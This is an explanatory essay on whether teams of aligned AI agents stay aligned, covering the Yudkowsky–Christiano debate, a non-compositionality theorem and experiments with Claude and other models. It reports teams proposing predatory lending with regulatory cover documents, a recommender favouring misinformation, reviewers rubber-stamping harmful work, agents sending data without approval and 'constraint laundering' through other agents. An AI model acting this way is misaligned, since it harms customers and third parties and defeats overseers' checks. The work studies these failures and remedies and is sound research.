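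Solving the cube is property X, which is easy to test. But people want a program that the AI optimised only for X, with no hidden purpose Y. No simple test can confirm this, because the tester would have to think of every possible Y. A careless team can start training with the test for X straight away, while a careful team has to solve a harder problem first. Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this kind might together delay the careful team by two years.

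Systems split into parts depend heavily on tests, and a reviewer usually tests whether a piece of work does what was assigned. A script can pass that test and also do something else. The extra behaviour may be harmless until another part of the system uses it.

Yudkowsky liked amplification because it seemed to offer a way around this problem. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. But he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, yet they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would probably be smarter than any of them, and its developers would have to trust it before they could use it to make trustworthy imitations. In that case, nearly all the work of alignment would go into the system that produced the small agents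 rather than the agents themselves.

A looser standard would require only that no human judge can tell the imitation from the person, but it would allow every Y that a human judge can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he had never planned to rely on it.

### What Christiano's plan needs

Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. For example, if a system searches through many possible answers for the one that people rate most highly, it may find an answer that fools them. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation of this kind, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and then repeat this.

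Yudkowsky warned that a team might become so large that it in effect runs an evolutionary search for whatever earns its members' approval. He expected such a search to find ways of manipulating the members, even if they mean well. Christiano accepted that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that this would put them "back to square one". He later stressed that he aimed to remove the pressure towards misalignment but had not shown that he could. He also worried that members might deliberately optimise to stay competitive, and that some ideas might spread through the team because they are good at spreading.

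Christiano's plan therefore depends on several further assumptions. One is that people can solve what he called informed oversight. An overseer smarter than the agent, with some insight into the agent's reasoning, would have to recognise when an action serves a hidden goal Y. Christiano expected to get this overseer from the previous round of amplification. People would oversee the first weak agent, a team built from that agent would oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Somebody has to ensure alignment in every round, but each overseer only has to judge an agent a little weaker than itself. This would make the task smaller at each step, although an error in an early round could affect all the later ones.

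The plan also needs worst-case reliability, because an agent that usually behaves well could still cause a catastrophe on a rare input. Christiano was considering three techniques: training an adversary to search for inputs that cause disasters, proving that no such input exists, and examining the model's internal workings. All three have serious gaps. The adversary may miss a failure that later occurs in the real world, a proof requires an exact statement of what counts as a disaster, and understanding a model's thoughts may take an overseer much smarter than the model. Christiano made the task easier by concentrating on malign failures, in which the model uses its intelligence to do something bad. He could accept ordinary mistakes, as long as making the agents less competent didn't also make them less aligned. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability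 was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Finally, small agents must be able to do difficult thinking together without harmful optimisation. Christiano thought this was where he and Yudkowsky really disagreed, and suggested running experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. In a paper later that year, Christiano and colleagues argued that teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of an AI do even 10% better than one, their answers are good enough to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Like Drexler, Christiano and his colleagues also pointed to the success of human organisations.

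That is again better evidence about capability than about alignment. An organisation can easily do things that none of its members would have chosen, and Yudkowsky's bureaucracy is an extreme example. Yudkowsky concluded that the method couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". Christiano accepted most of the difficulties but thought other approaches to alignment faced them too, and he didn't see why Yudkowsky expected them to be so hard.

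### Two safe agents and a forbidden goal

A property is compositional if a system always has it when all of the system's parts do. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that one kind of safety is not compositional.

A capability is something a system can do, such as search a database or send an email. A dependency is a rule by which some capabilities make another one available. A dependency is conjunctive if it requires two or more capabilities at the same time. For example, an AI arranging a trip to Paris can book the flight only once it has both a price and the result of a visa check. A forbidden goal is a capability the designer wants nobody to reach.

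The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything it can lead to. Computing it means starting with *A*, adding the results of every rule whose prerequisites are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden goal.

The smallest counterexample has three capabilities and one rule. Spera leaves them abstract, but they could easily come from the company that is moving its database:

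- *u*₁ is reading customer records.
- *u*₂ is sending files outside the company.
- *f*, the forbidden goal, is leaking customer records.

The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* available.

Suppose one agent has only *u*₁ and another has only *u*₂. The rule requires both, so it doesn't apply to either agent alone. Their closures are just {*u*₁} and {*u*₂}, and both agents are safe. If they work together, they start with {*u*₁, *u*₂}, so the rule applies and adds *f*. The closure is now {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which contains the forbidden goal, so the team is unsafe.

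Safe agents can form an unsafe team only if there is a conjunctive rule, meaning one with more than one prerequisite. If every rule had a single prerequisite, any goal the team reached would trace back to one starting capability. The agent with that capability could have reached the same goal alone, so it would have failed its own safety check.

Spera's contribution is to state the problem exactly for AI agents. Spera doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, and notes that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain extra privileges by combining permissions. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), rewrites the counterexample as a one-line program in Datalog, a simple logical language for querying databases. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves for a more general model of agents that two agents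 can each be safe alone and unsafe together, and that no list of approved agents can pick out exactly the safe pairs.

The agents in Spera's theorem have no intentions or understanding, so the theorem doesn't prove Yudkowsky's argument. It concerns only what a team could do. Two agents may be able to leak customer records and never do so. Agents may also be badly misaligned even if together they can't reach anything on the forbidden list.

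### When checking the parts is enough

The theorem shows that checking parts one by one does not, in general, guarantee that the whole is safe. Spera makes the stronger claim that an architecture which validates its components separately has no formal guarantee of safety, "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". That is true if designers check only whether each part is safe on its own, but they can check the parts for a stricter property.

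Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, so a designer can choose a list of capabilities that is safe as a whole and admit only agents whose capabilities are all on it. Any team of such agents is safe, because their combined capabilities are still on the list. The company could list reading customer records or sending files outside, but not both. This prevents the leak, but it would hinder a company that has good reasons to do both. The method also requires the designer to think about the whole system when choosing the list.

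Engineers have a more flexible method, called an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies what a part may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The agent may assume that a policy service gives it valid information about what it may authorise, and it must guarantee that every refund stays within the authorised limit. If the service supplies false information, the agent can pay out far too much without breaking its contract, so the company has to trust the policy service as well.

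Contracts can make a whole team safe, but only if they fit together. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent *i* has an obligation φᵢ, and the obligations certify the team only if together they imply the safety goal Φ for the whole system:

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ Φ

Suppose Φ is the requirement that no customer record leaves the company. The first agent promises never to send anything outside, and the second promises never to read the customer database. Both agents could keep their promises and still violate Φ, because the first could read a record and pass it to the second, which could send it to someone outside the company.

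Under a better pair of promises, the first agent puts anything it takes from the database only in a private folder, and the second sends files only from a public one. If the folders are the only way for data to pass between the agents, and no other part of the system can read customer records, these promises imply Φ. Someone has to check that implication first. Each agent can then be checked separately against its own promise.

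The agents may also rely on one another's promises. This can be sound even though it looks circular. If each agent must keep its promise as long as the others have kept theirs so far, none can be the first to break one.

### How often safe parts fail together

A counterexample proves that something can happen, but not that it happens often. Spera looked for conjunctive dependencies in 900 records of AI systems using several software tools, taken from two public collections, and found them in 42.6% of the records (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). Tests on two more collections were still pending.

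So the conjunctive dependencies that the counterexample relies on are common. Most may well be harmless, though, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Spera acknowledges that the figures don't show that any safety incident occurred.

The original study also found that a simple planner made errors in 38.2% of the conjunctive cases with realistic timing, by going ahead before all the prerequisites were ready. In the follow-up, which is less careful, Spera describes each of these errors as two safe sets combining to reach something forbidden. But using a tool too early is an engineering mistake, and the tool need not lead to anything forbidden.

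The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that a team of aligned language models isn't necessarily aligned, because changing the order in which the agents speak can greatly change the outcome even when they all have the same normative instructions. This is decent evidence that testing agents separately won't predict what they do together, but weaker evidence that they will do harm, since a different outcome isn't always worse.

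Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, likewise argues that developers have to establish alignment again at each level, first for a model, then a group of models, then the society around them. But he points out that the studies he cites define alignment in different ways, and that none of them first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), which compare teams of models with single models, did not establish this either. A team in these studies might therefore behave badly because its members were already slightly misaligned, because of how they interacted, or both.

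### Who has to make the missing check

Somebody or something has to check the whole system, but the theorem doesn't imply that the checker must be a general agent. Once the capabilities, dependencies and forbidden goals are written down, ordinary code can compute the closure. The time this takes grows roughly with *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of dependency rules and *k* the largest number of prerequisites in any rule. With 100 capabilities and 200 rules that have at most three prerequisites each, *n* + *mk* is at most 700, which is a trivial amount of work for a computer.

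Spera also describes a check for teams whose membership keeps changing. The designer lists the minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. In the leak example, the list includes {*u*₁, *u*₂} and {*f*}. A team is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include everything in one of these sets. Preparing the list can be very slow for a large system, but the designer only does this once for a given set of rules, and checking a team against the list is quick.

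The check is harder if it has to follow what the agents do, not just what they are capable of. Franco and Gershenson show that if the agents have limited memory and their tools always finish, a computer can in principle determine whether the team is safe by treating it as one agent and simulating it until it repeats a state. But if each agent can be in 1,000 states, a team of five can be in up to 10¹⁵, and nobody could finish the simulation for a realistic team of language models.

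The quick check avoids this by relying on rules that somebody wrote down. If the company's rules don't mention that reading records and sending files can together cause a leak, the program will approve the two agents in the counterexample. The danger at PocketOS also came from a combination of permissions and settings. A program with the right rule could have detected it instantly, but somebody would have had to think of that rule first.

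Writing the rules takes broad knowledge of the business and its software, but people can do it in advance, without time pressure, and others can review their work. For routine jobs like a database migration, this seems much easier than trusting an agent to notice every danger as it works. It would be much harder for Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, because a team that invents new technology also creates new dependencies, and the people writing the rules may not understand those dependencies any better than the team does.

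## How teams of aligned models drop constraints that one model keeps

Spera's theorem leaves open what real models do when they work together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same jobs to a single model and to teams of copies of that model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the main model in the study, the teams did better on the client's business goals and worse on ethics. The gap depended heavily on the model, so "can be" is more accurate than the "are" in the first version's title, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*.

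### Ten consulting jobs and two programs

In ten of the twelve tasks, an AI consultancy receives a client's request and writes a proposal. Shen and colleagues based each request on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so each of these tasks contains a temptation that a real organisation gave in to. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, and its data show that the most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities who refinance and pay late fees. The task is based on the case against Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. Other clients want to sell more painkillers, cut hospital costs, lay off staff or influence opinion before an election.

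The consultancy has managers, specialists and interns. For example, a research director may oversee the work while a cost analyst makes projections and an intern searches the web. In each round, every agent can email the agents on its contact list. A communications director collects the contributions and writes the proposal, and the graders see only that proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and has to simulate a discussion among them before writing. This controls for the possibility that playing a consultant is enough to explain the difference.

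In the other two tasks, a project manager splits a software job into tickets and assigns them to coders. The coders share one codebase, and each needs another coder's approval for finished work. Coders can communicate only through these approval requests.

One program has to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which some are labelled as misinformation. It should attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5%. Shen and colleagues assigned the view counts themselves and gave false articles higher counts on average. The other program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

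No program can meet both targets in either task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show this for sepsis in *Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up on the same data. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That averages $1,080 across all 100 patients, which exceeds the limit of $1,000 per patient. Every system therefore has to miss at least one target, and the experiment measures which ones it misses.

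Shen and colleagues gave each result a business score and an ethics score, both scaled from 0 to 1. They scored the software tasks by running the finished program on new data. For the consulting tasks, they averaged grades from seven language models from different developers, which rated the proposals from 1 to 7. The ethics rubric for these proposals has eight questions about issues such as discrimination and privacy, adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. They ran each consulting scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times.

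### The size of the gap

With Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale, nearly half of its range. Given the bank's request, one single agent refused to help target vulnerable people and proposed transparent fees and financial education instead. A team proposed looking for customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000 and selling them loans built around 18-month refinancing cycles. It also planned documents to defend this to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent averaged 1.0 on ethics and 0.1 on business in this scenario, while the team averaged 0.35 and 0.8.

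Refusals explain about 22% of the gap. Single agents refuse more often than teams, and refusals get close to full marks for ethics, so Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, along with proposals that abandoned the client's request for something else. The gap shrank to 2.27 points. In the painkiller scenario, for example, single agents that did the job scored 5.16, compared with 3.42 for teams. This test is probably hard on single agents, because it excludes the runs in which they were most cautious.

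Another worry is that the graders were language models, which may give cautious wording higher scores. Shen and colleagues paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one or how the models had graded it. The raters judged what would happen if a company followed the proposal, not how it was phrased. They gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, roughly the difference between "moderate concern" and "minor or no concern" on their four-level scale. Leaving out the 14 refusals barely changed the result (0.38 against 0.70).

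Human raters also found the gap, so it is unlikely to be just a quirk of model graders. The model graders found a larger gap on the same proposals (0.85, against 0.42 for the human raters). But only one person rated each proposal, and each rater saw only two or three scenarios, so it is impossible to tell from these ratings how often two people would agree or whether some raters were harsher than others. The raters were also members of the public, not experts in ethics or law.

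The gaps were smaller in the software tasks, at about 0.14 for the news recommender and 0.15 for sepsis. Single agents scored around 0.95 on ethics, while teams scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 whether they had two agents or eight, so most of the loss came with the move from one agent to two. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The structure made little difference, but the number of agents with instructions to ignore ethics mattered much more.

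### How the constraint gets lost

In one run of the news task, the single agent ranked articles by the formula

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

An article with a risk of 0.9 loses 63% of its score. The team in the corresponding run used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence,

and put the highest totals first. With a confidence of 0.9, an article that is almost certainly false (0.9) gets 0.90, and one that is probably true (0.1) gets 0.34. As a result, 88% of the team's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent. The single agent still missed the 5% target by a wide margin, but it was at least trying to hit it. The team's list attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million.

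Another agent on the same team had written documentation that described keeping misinformation low as a goal. Shen and colleagues explain that neither agent saw the other's work. The two agents shared a codebase and could have looked, but nobody was assigned to compare their work.

The team's formula would make sense for listing the articles that fact-checkers should look at first. If the coder meant it for something like that, no agent decided to trade truth for views, and the team only combined two pieces that didn't fit together. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary capability failures can produce alignment failures. In either case, an operator who wants to prevent the harm would need somebody to compare the pieces.

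More often, the constraint never reached the agent doing the work. Managers divided the job into narrow tickets, and anything they left out of a ticket tended to be missing from the finished work. In the news task, single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on the language model alone in 37 of 50. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned web searches or financial projections did the work without raising any.

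When a manager splits a job among agents, the business goal is more likely to survive than the ethical constraint. A financial projection is already about money, so the agent making it doesn't need a reminder that the client wants profits. But whether the plan exploits poor borrowers depends on how the projection, the choice of customers and the loan terms fit together. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. A single agent sees the whole plan, so nobody has to tell it which part the constraint applies to. Once the job is split, alignment depends partly on whoever writes the task descriptions.

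Some agents noticed a problem, but this often didn't change the outcome. Some emailed their teammates, who ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. Others added warnings to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to training that makes models accommodating. The bank's proposal, which included predatory loans and a plan for compliance documents, looks like a result of this habit.

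When a single agent refuses, the job ends, but when one member of a team refuses, the others may carry on. Suppose a model would refuse the bank's request 40% of the time, and five copies decide independently. If any willing copy can carry on, the team refuses only when all five do, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If a single objection could stop the work, they would stop it about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Real copies of one model wouldn't decide independently, so the two figures would be closer together. Still, a team's good intent and judgement can be wasted if the members who object have no authority to stop the work.

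Reviewers made little use of their authority. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent that had written the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, yet it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer also makes the other agents less careful, since each can assume that ethics is someone else's responsibility. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture from reading transcripts.

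*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a similar contrast in a separate experiment. A team of agents gradually built a false picture of its own organisation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The author also speculates that agents stick too closely to their job descriptions.

### An older list of team failures

Teams of models also fail in these ways when ethics isn't involved. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure from a study of 150 records of teams at work, and presents a collection of more than 1,600 such records from seven frameworks for running teams. It sorts the failures into problems in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the work. The incomplete tickets fit the first category, the ignored emails the second,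 and the careless approvals the third.

Cemri and Pan's group studied why teams often perform little better than single agents. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the same kinds of breakdown occurred in teams that did very well on the business goal. These breakdowns are harder to notice, because a program can run perfectly and earn more money after the team loses an ethical requirement, whereas losing a technical one may make it crash.

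Later work has revised the list more than the broad categories. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (July 2026), Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues argued that no fixed list can anticipate failures that depend on a system's particular roles or subject matter. Their software draws up a new list from each system's own records. Lists for six subjects overlapped by only 14% on average. But the original list remained useful. On one set of programming problems, an agent that used it for feedback solved 68%, compared with 70% for an agent with a tailored list.

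Other researchers still use the original list. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies when an agent should consult a stronger model, applied the list to failed runs and found that agents on a programming benchmark often ignored the advice they received. A language model labelled the failures, and people agreed with its main label in 35 of 40 cases. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models were much less reliable when they labelled failures in whole debates without further help, so counts based on a model's labels need some human checking.

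In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2025 categories assume cooperative agents and so miss problems such as leaks and deception between agents that represent different people or companies. They studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents delegated work, they often dropped or changed constraints such as price ceilings and approval requirements. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The loss of constraints is therefore not limited to Opus 4.1 or to one developer's models.

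### Whether a better model closes the gap

If teams misbehave because their members are slightly misaligned, better members might solve the problem. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent. A smaller gap wouldn't be enough to show that teams themselves had improved in the way they hoped, so they fitted a regression to separate two possible effects:

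score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × team × newer

Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₁ is the gap between teams and single agents with Opus 4.1. β₂ is the change in single agents from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, and β₃ is the extra change in teams, so the gap with Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃. If the increase in caution is the same for teams and single agents, β₃ is zero and the gap stays the same. If good behaviour carries over fully to teams, β₃ cancels β₁ and the gap disappears.

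For the ethics scores, they found:

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change in single agents (β₂) | Extra change in teams (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap almost disappears, and nearly all of the improvement is in the teams. In the news task, single agents and teams both improve by 0.213, so the gap doesn't change. One likely reason is that most single agents using the newer model, Opus 4.5, combined a language model with fixed rules, while most teams using it still left the rules out.

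With the better model, the teams' business advantage mostly disappeared along with the ethics gap. The advantage fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. Keeping it while behaving well would have been difficult in tasks where the two goals conflict, but the loss matters to anyone who splits up a system to get more out of it. Despite the better averages, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores for the car factory and the election campaign.

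It is hard to say why the gap closed in the cases where it did. Opus 4.5 is both more capable and better tested than Opus 4.1, and either difference might help a manager write fuller tickets. Progress also doesn't seem steady, since Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability across five Claude models.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini. The OpenAI results are weaker evidence that teams are safe than they first appear. GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores as a single agent, so a team had less good behaviour to lose. GPT-5-Mini teams often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and they did worse than single agents on the business goals, so their results tell us little about teams that can coordinate.

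Scoring the models against Claude's constitution may be another reason, because OpenAI didn't train its models on it. Shen and colleagues therefore wrote a second rubric from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. With this rubric, single agents scored 1.4 points higher than teams on the bank's request and 0.3 points higher in a scenario about valuing a company. Most other scenarios showed no clear difference. It is unclear how much weight to give these scores, because Shen and colleagues didn't know whether OpenAI had trained these particular models to follow the Model Spec, and parts of it describe instructions that their tests didn't include.

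### Conflicts and graders chosen in advance

Shen and colleagues designed every task so that ethics and profit would conflict. Their results therefore can't show how often teams drop constraints in ordinary work, where an honest solution is usually good enough. The researchers claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model's good behaviour doesn't carry over to a team. The built-in conflict helps test this narrower claim because it shows what each system gives up.

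The design also means that "more effective" and "less aligned" are partly the same finding. In the software tasks, a system that moves towards one goal nearly always moves away from the other. In the consultancy, the business rubric marks down proposals that turn to a "more generic or ethical problem". It also favours fast results by scoring the value the client will get within three months, so a fine that arrives years later has little effect on the score. The team's plan for the bank scored well on business, but a bank might not want it, given the penalties that followed Countrywide's lending.

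The software results are the most reliable because no model had to judge them, but the effects are smaller and vary with the set-up. For Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task, Shen and colleagues found a gap of about 15 points out of 100. Srinivasan and colleagues organised the team differently and found a gap of only about 5 points.

Shen and colleagues measured Claude models mainly against Anthropic's own specification. This is a reasonable way to test whether trained behaviour survives in a team, as they wanted to do, but it doesn't establish that the single agent made the better choice. With Opus 4.5, most single agents in the sepsis task wrote simple programs that tended to treat every patient. Such a program scores close to 1.0 on ethics but is useless for deciding whom to treat. Some teams instead found solutions to the loan and sepsis tasks that combined a high ethics score with a moderate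 business score, and a hospital with a limited budget might well prefer one of the sepsis solutions.

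## The orchestrator, the safety lead and systems with nobody in charge

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, when a team lost an ethical constraint, the manager had often left it out of the tickets it wrote. An orchestrator may never touch a database or write code, but it determines what information the other parts get about the job. It is therefore the first place to look for the judgement that a single agent would have had to supply.

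### What an orchestrator decides

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. Whoever delegates has to define the worker's role, resources and permissions, and decide how often it reports back and how to verify the result.

In the company's database migration, this gives the orchestrator a lot of control. It chooses which requirements go into each worker's instructions. If the company's contracts forbid storing customer data abroad, the worker that sets up the new database gets that requirement only if the orchestrator passes it on. The orchestrator also chooses what information each worker sees, and therefore which workers could detect a conflict between two parts of the job. It also decides when the work is finished, because it accepts the scripts and writes the report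 that the employee reads before approving the deletion.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule that should reduce the need to trust workers. The orchestrator hands out a task only if somebody can verify the result, and otherwise keeps splitting it until the pieces can be verified. This seems sensible for scripts, but a harmful purpose often becomes visible only when someone combines the results, as they acknowledge, and in most designs the orchestrator does the combining.

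Workers could in principle refuse a bad instruction, but Tomašev and colleagues say that current models carry out nearly any instruction that doesn't trigger a firm safety rule, without asking whether it is right. They call this range of instructions the zone of indifference, a term from organisation theory. In a long chain of delegation, each agent may then act as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

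The orchestrator's own rules may not help either. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, describes "constraint laundering", in which an agent that is forbidden to do something calls on another agent that isn't. If the company forbids its orchestrator to delete records but forgets to give the workers the same rule, the orchestrator can have a worker delete them without breaking its own rules. This could happen without any harmful intent, for example if the orchestrator asks a worker to free up disk space.

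Some evidence suggests that orchestrators cause most failures in practice. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of system, including research assistants and coding teams, and attributed 32.4% of them to the workers and a substantial majority to the orchestrator. These were failures to complete the task, which may have different causes from safety failures. The orchestrator also has the hardest job, so its large share of the failures doesn't show that it performs unusually badly.

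Removing the orchestrator could easily make things worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator that could catch mistakes before combining the work. Again, these were task errors, unrelated to ethics. But if the coordinator is also the main check on the other agents' mistakes, the system depends on it even more.

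*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a preliminary study of a single model, warns that people are especially likely to assume an orchestrator is safe because it is so capable.

### How a requirement loses its force

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, studied a system in which only the orchestrator reads the user's request. The orchestrator copies out each requirement and adds a rule that a program can check. Ordinary code then signs the list so that nobody can change it unnoticed on its way to the other agents. The code also checks the final decision against the list.

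The signature can't correct a list that was wrong when the code signed it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the orchestrator's list with a perfect one for one model, Qwen3-8B, the remaining unsafe decisions disappeared. So the remaining risk came from how the orchestrator read the request, a step they call "the trust boundary". Their requests were artificial, with a limited number of settings and requirements that a program could score exactly. Real requests often include requirements that are harder to turn into rules, such as treating customers fairly, so reading them correctly probably takes more judgement.

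A requirement can also stay in the text but stop having any effect. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notices that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document outside the company. The handoff to the next agent mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the problem and asks to send the document anyway.

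Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes, each beginning with a reviewer that had correctly identified the problem. When the handoff passed on the reviewer's full finding, the next agent never chose the forbidden action. When the handoff left the problem for someone else, the requirement stopped being binding in 76.7% of cases and the agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising damaged more handoffs (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%).

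They then tried two repairs on a set of damaged handoffs that had led to the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they added back the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. It fell to 1.6% when they left the handoffs unchanged but told the receiving agent to check that it had authorisation. The first repair relies on whoever writes the handoff, while the second shifts some of that reliance to the receiving agent, which then needs to know what counts as authorisation.

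These rates probably overstate the problem for workers that use their own judgment. Sun and colleagues' agents normally had to treat the handoff as authoritative and not stop for a warning alone, and they couldn't see the full policy. But a worker in a decomposed system often has the same limits, because its role is kept narrow by having it see less and follow instructions.

### One manager and eight coders

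Srinivasan and colleagues looked for ways to make a team behave as well as a single agent. They reused the sepsis and news tasks, in which no program can meet both the safety target and the business target. A project manager split each task into eight modules and gave each module to a different coder. The manager could read the shared files but not edit them, and the coders couldn't message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

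On the sepsis task, the safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program catches. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored about 59 points lower than single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17, so better models don't consistently make worse teams. Testing a model alone, or even testing a team of its copies on one job, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on the next job.

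The researchers also gave some single agents two extra sentences about their responsibility for safety. They compared each remedy with the range between the ordinary single agent and this more cautious one, because a remedy might otherwise seem to work only because it reminded the agents to care about safety.

They tried many remedies:

- In a group chat, all nine agents could discuss the work and raise problems.
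- Reviewers had to approve each module. These were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, and some had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- Every coder heard that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, in any module.
- Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and shared it with all the coders.
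- The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and free to change any file.

Review, including safety review, didn't reliably help. Neither did making everyone responsible or sending all concerns to the manager. The results for the other remedies on the sepsis task, in points gained over the ordinary team, varied widely:

| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent |
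|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +4.7 |

Only teams with both the document and the safety lead reliably reached the single agents' range. With Mythos Preview, they went almost 25 points above the ordinary single agent. That may not be an improvement, because a program usually catches more sepsis by treating more patients, including many who don't have it. The remedies ranked much the same in the worst tenth of runs.

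On the news task, the safety lead alone added only 1.5 points on average across the five models. The document added 5.3 points and the two together added 8.5, compared with 12.4 for the single agent. With Opus 4.6, even the two together left teams 8 points short of the single agent.

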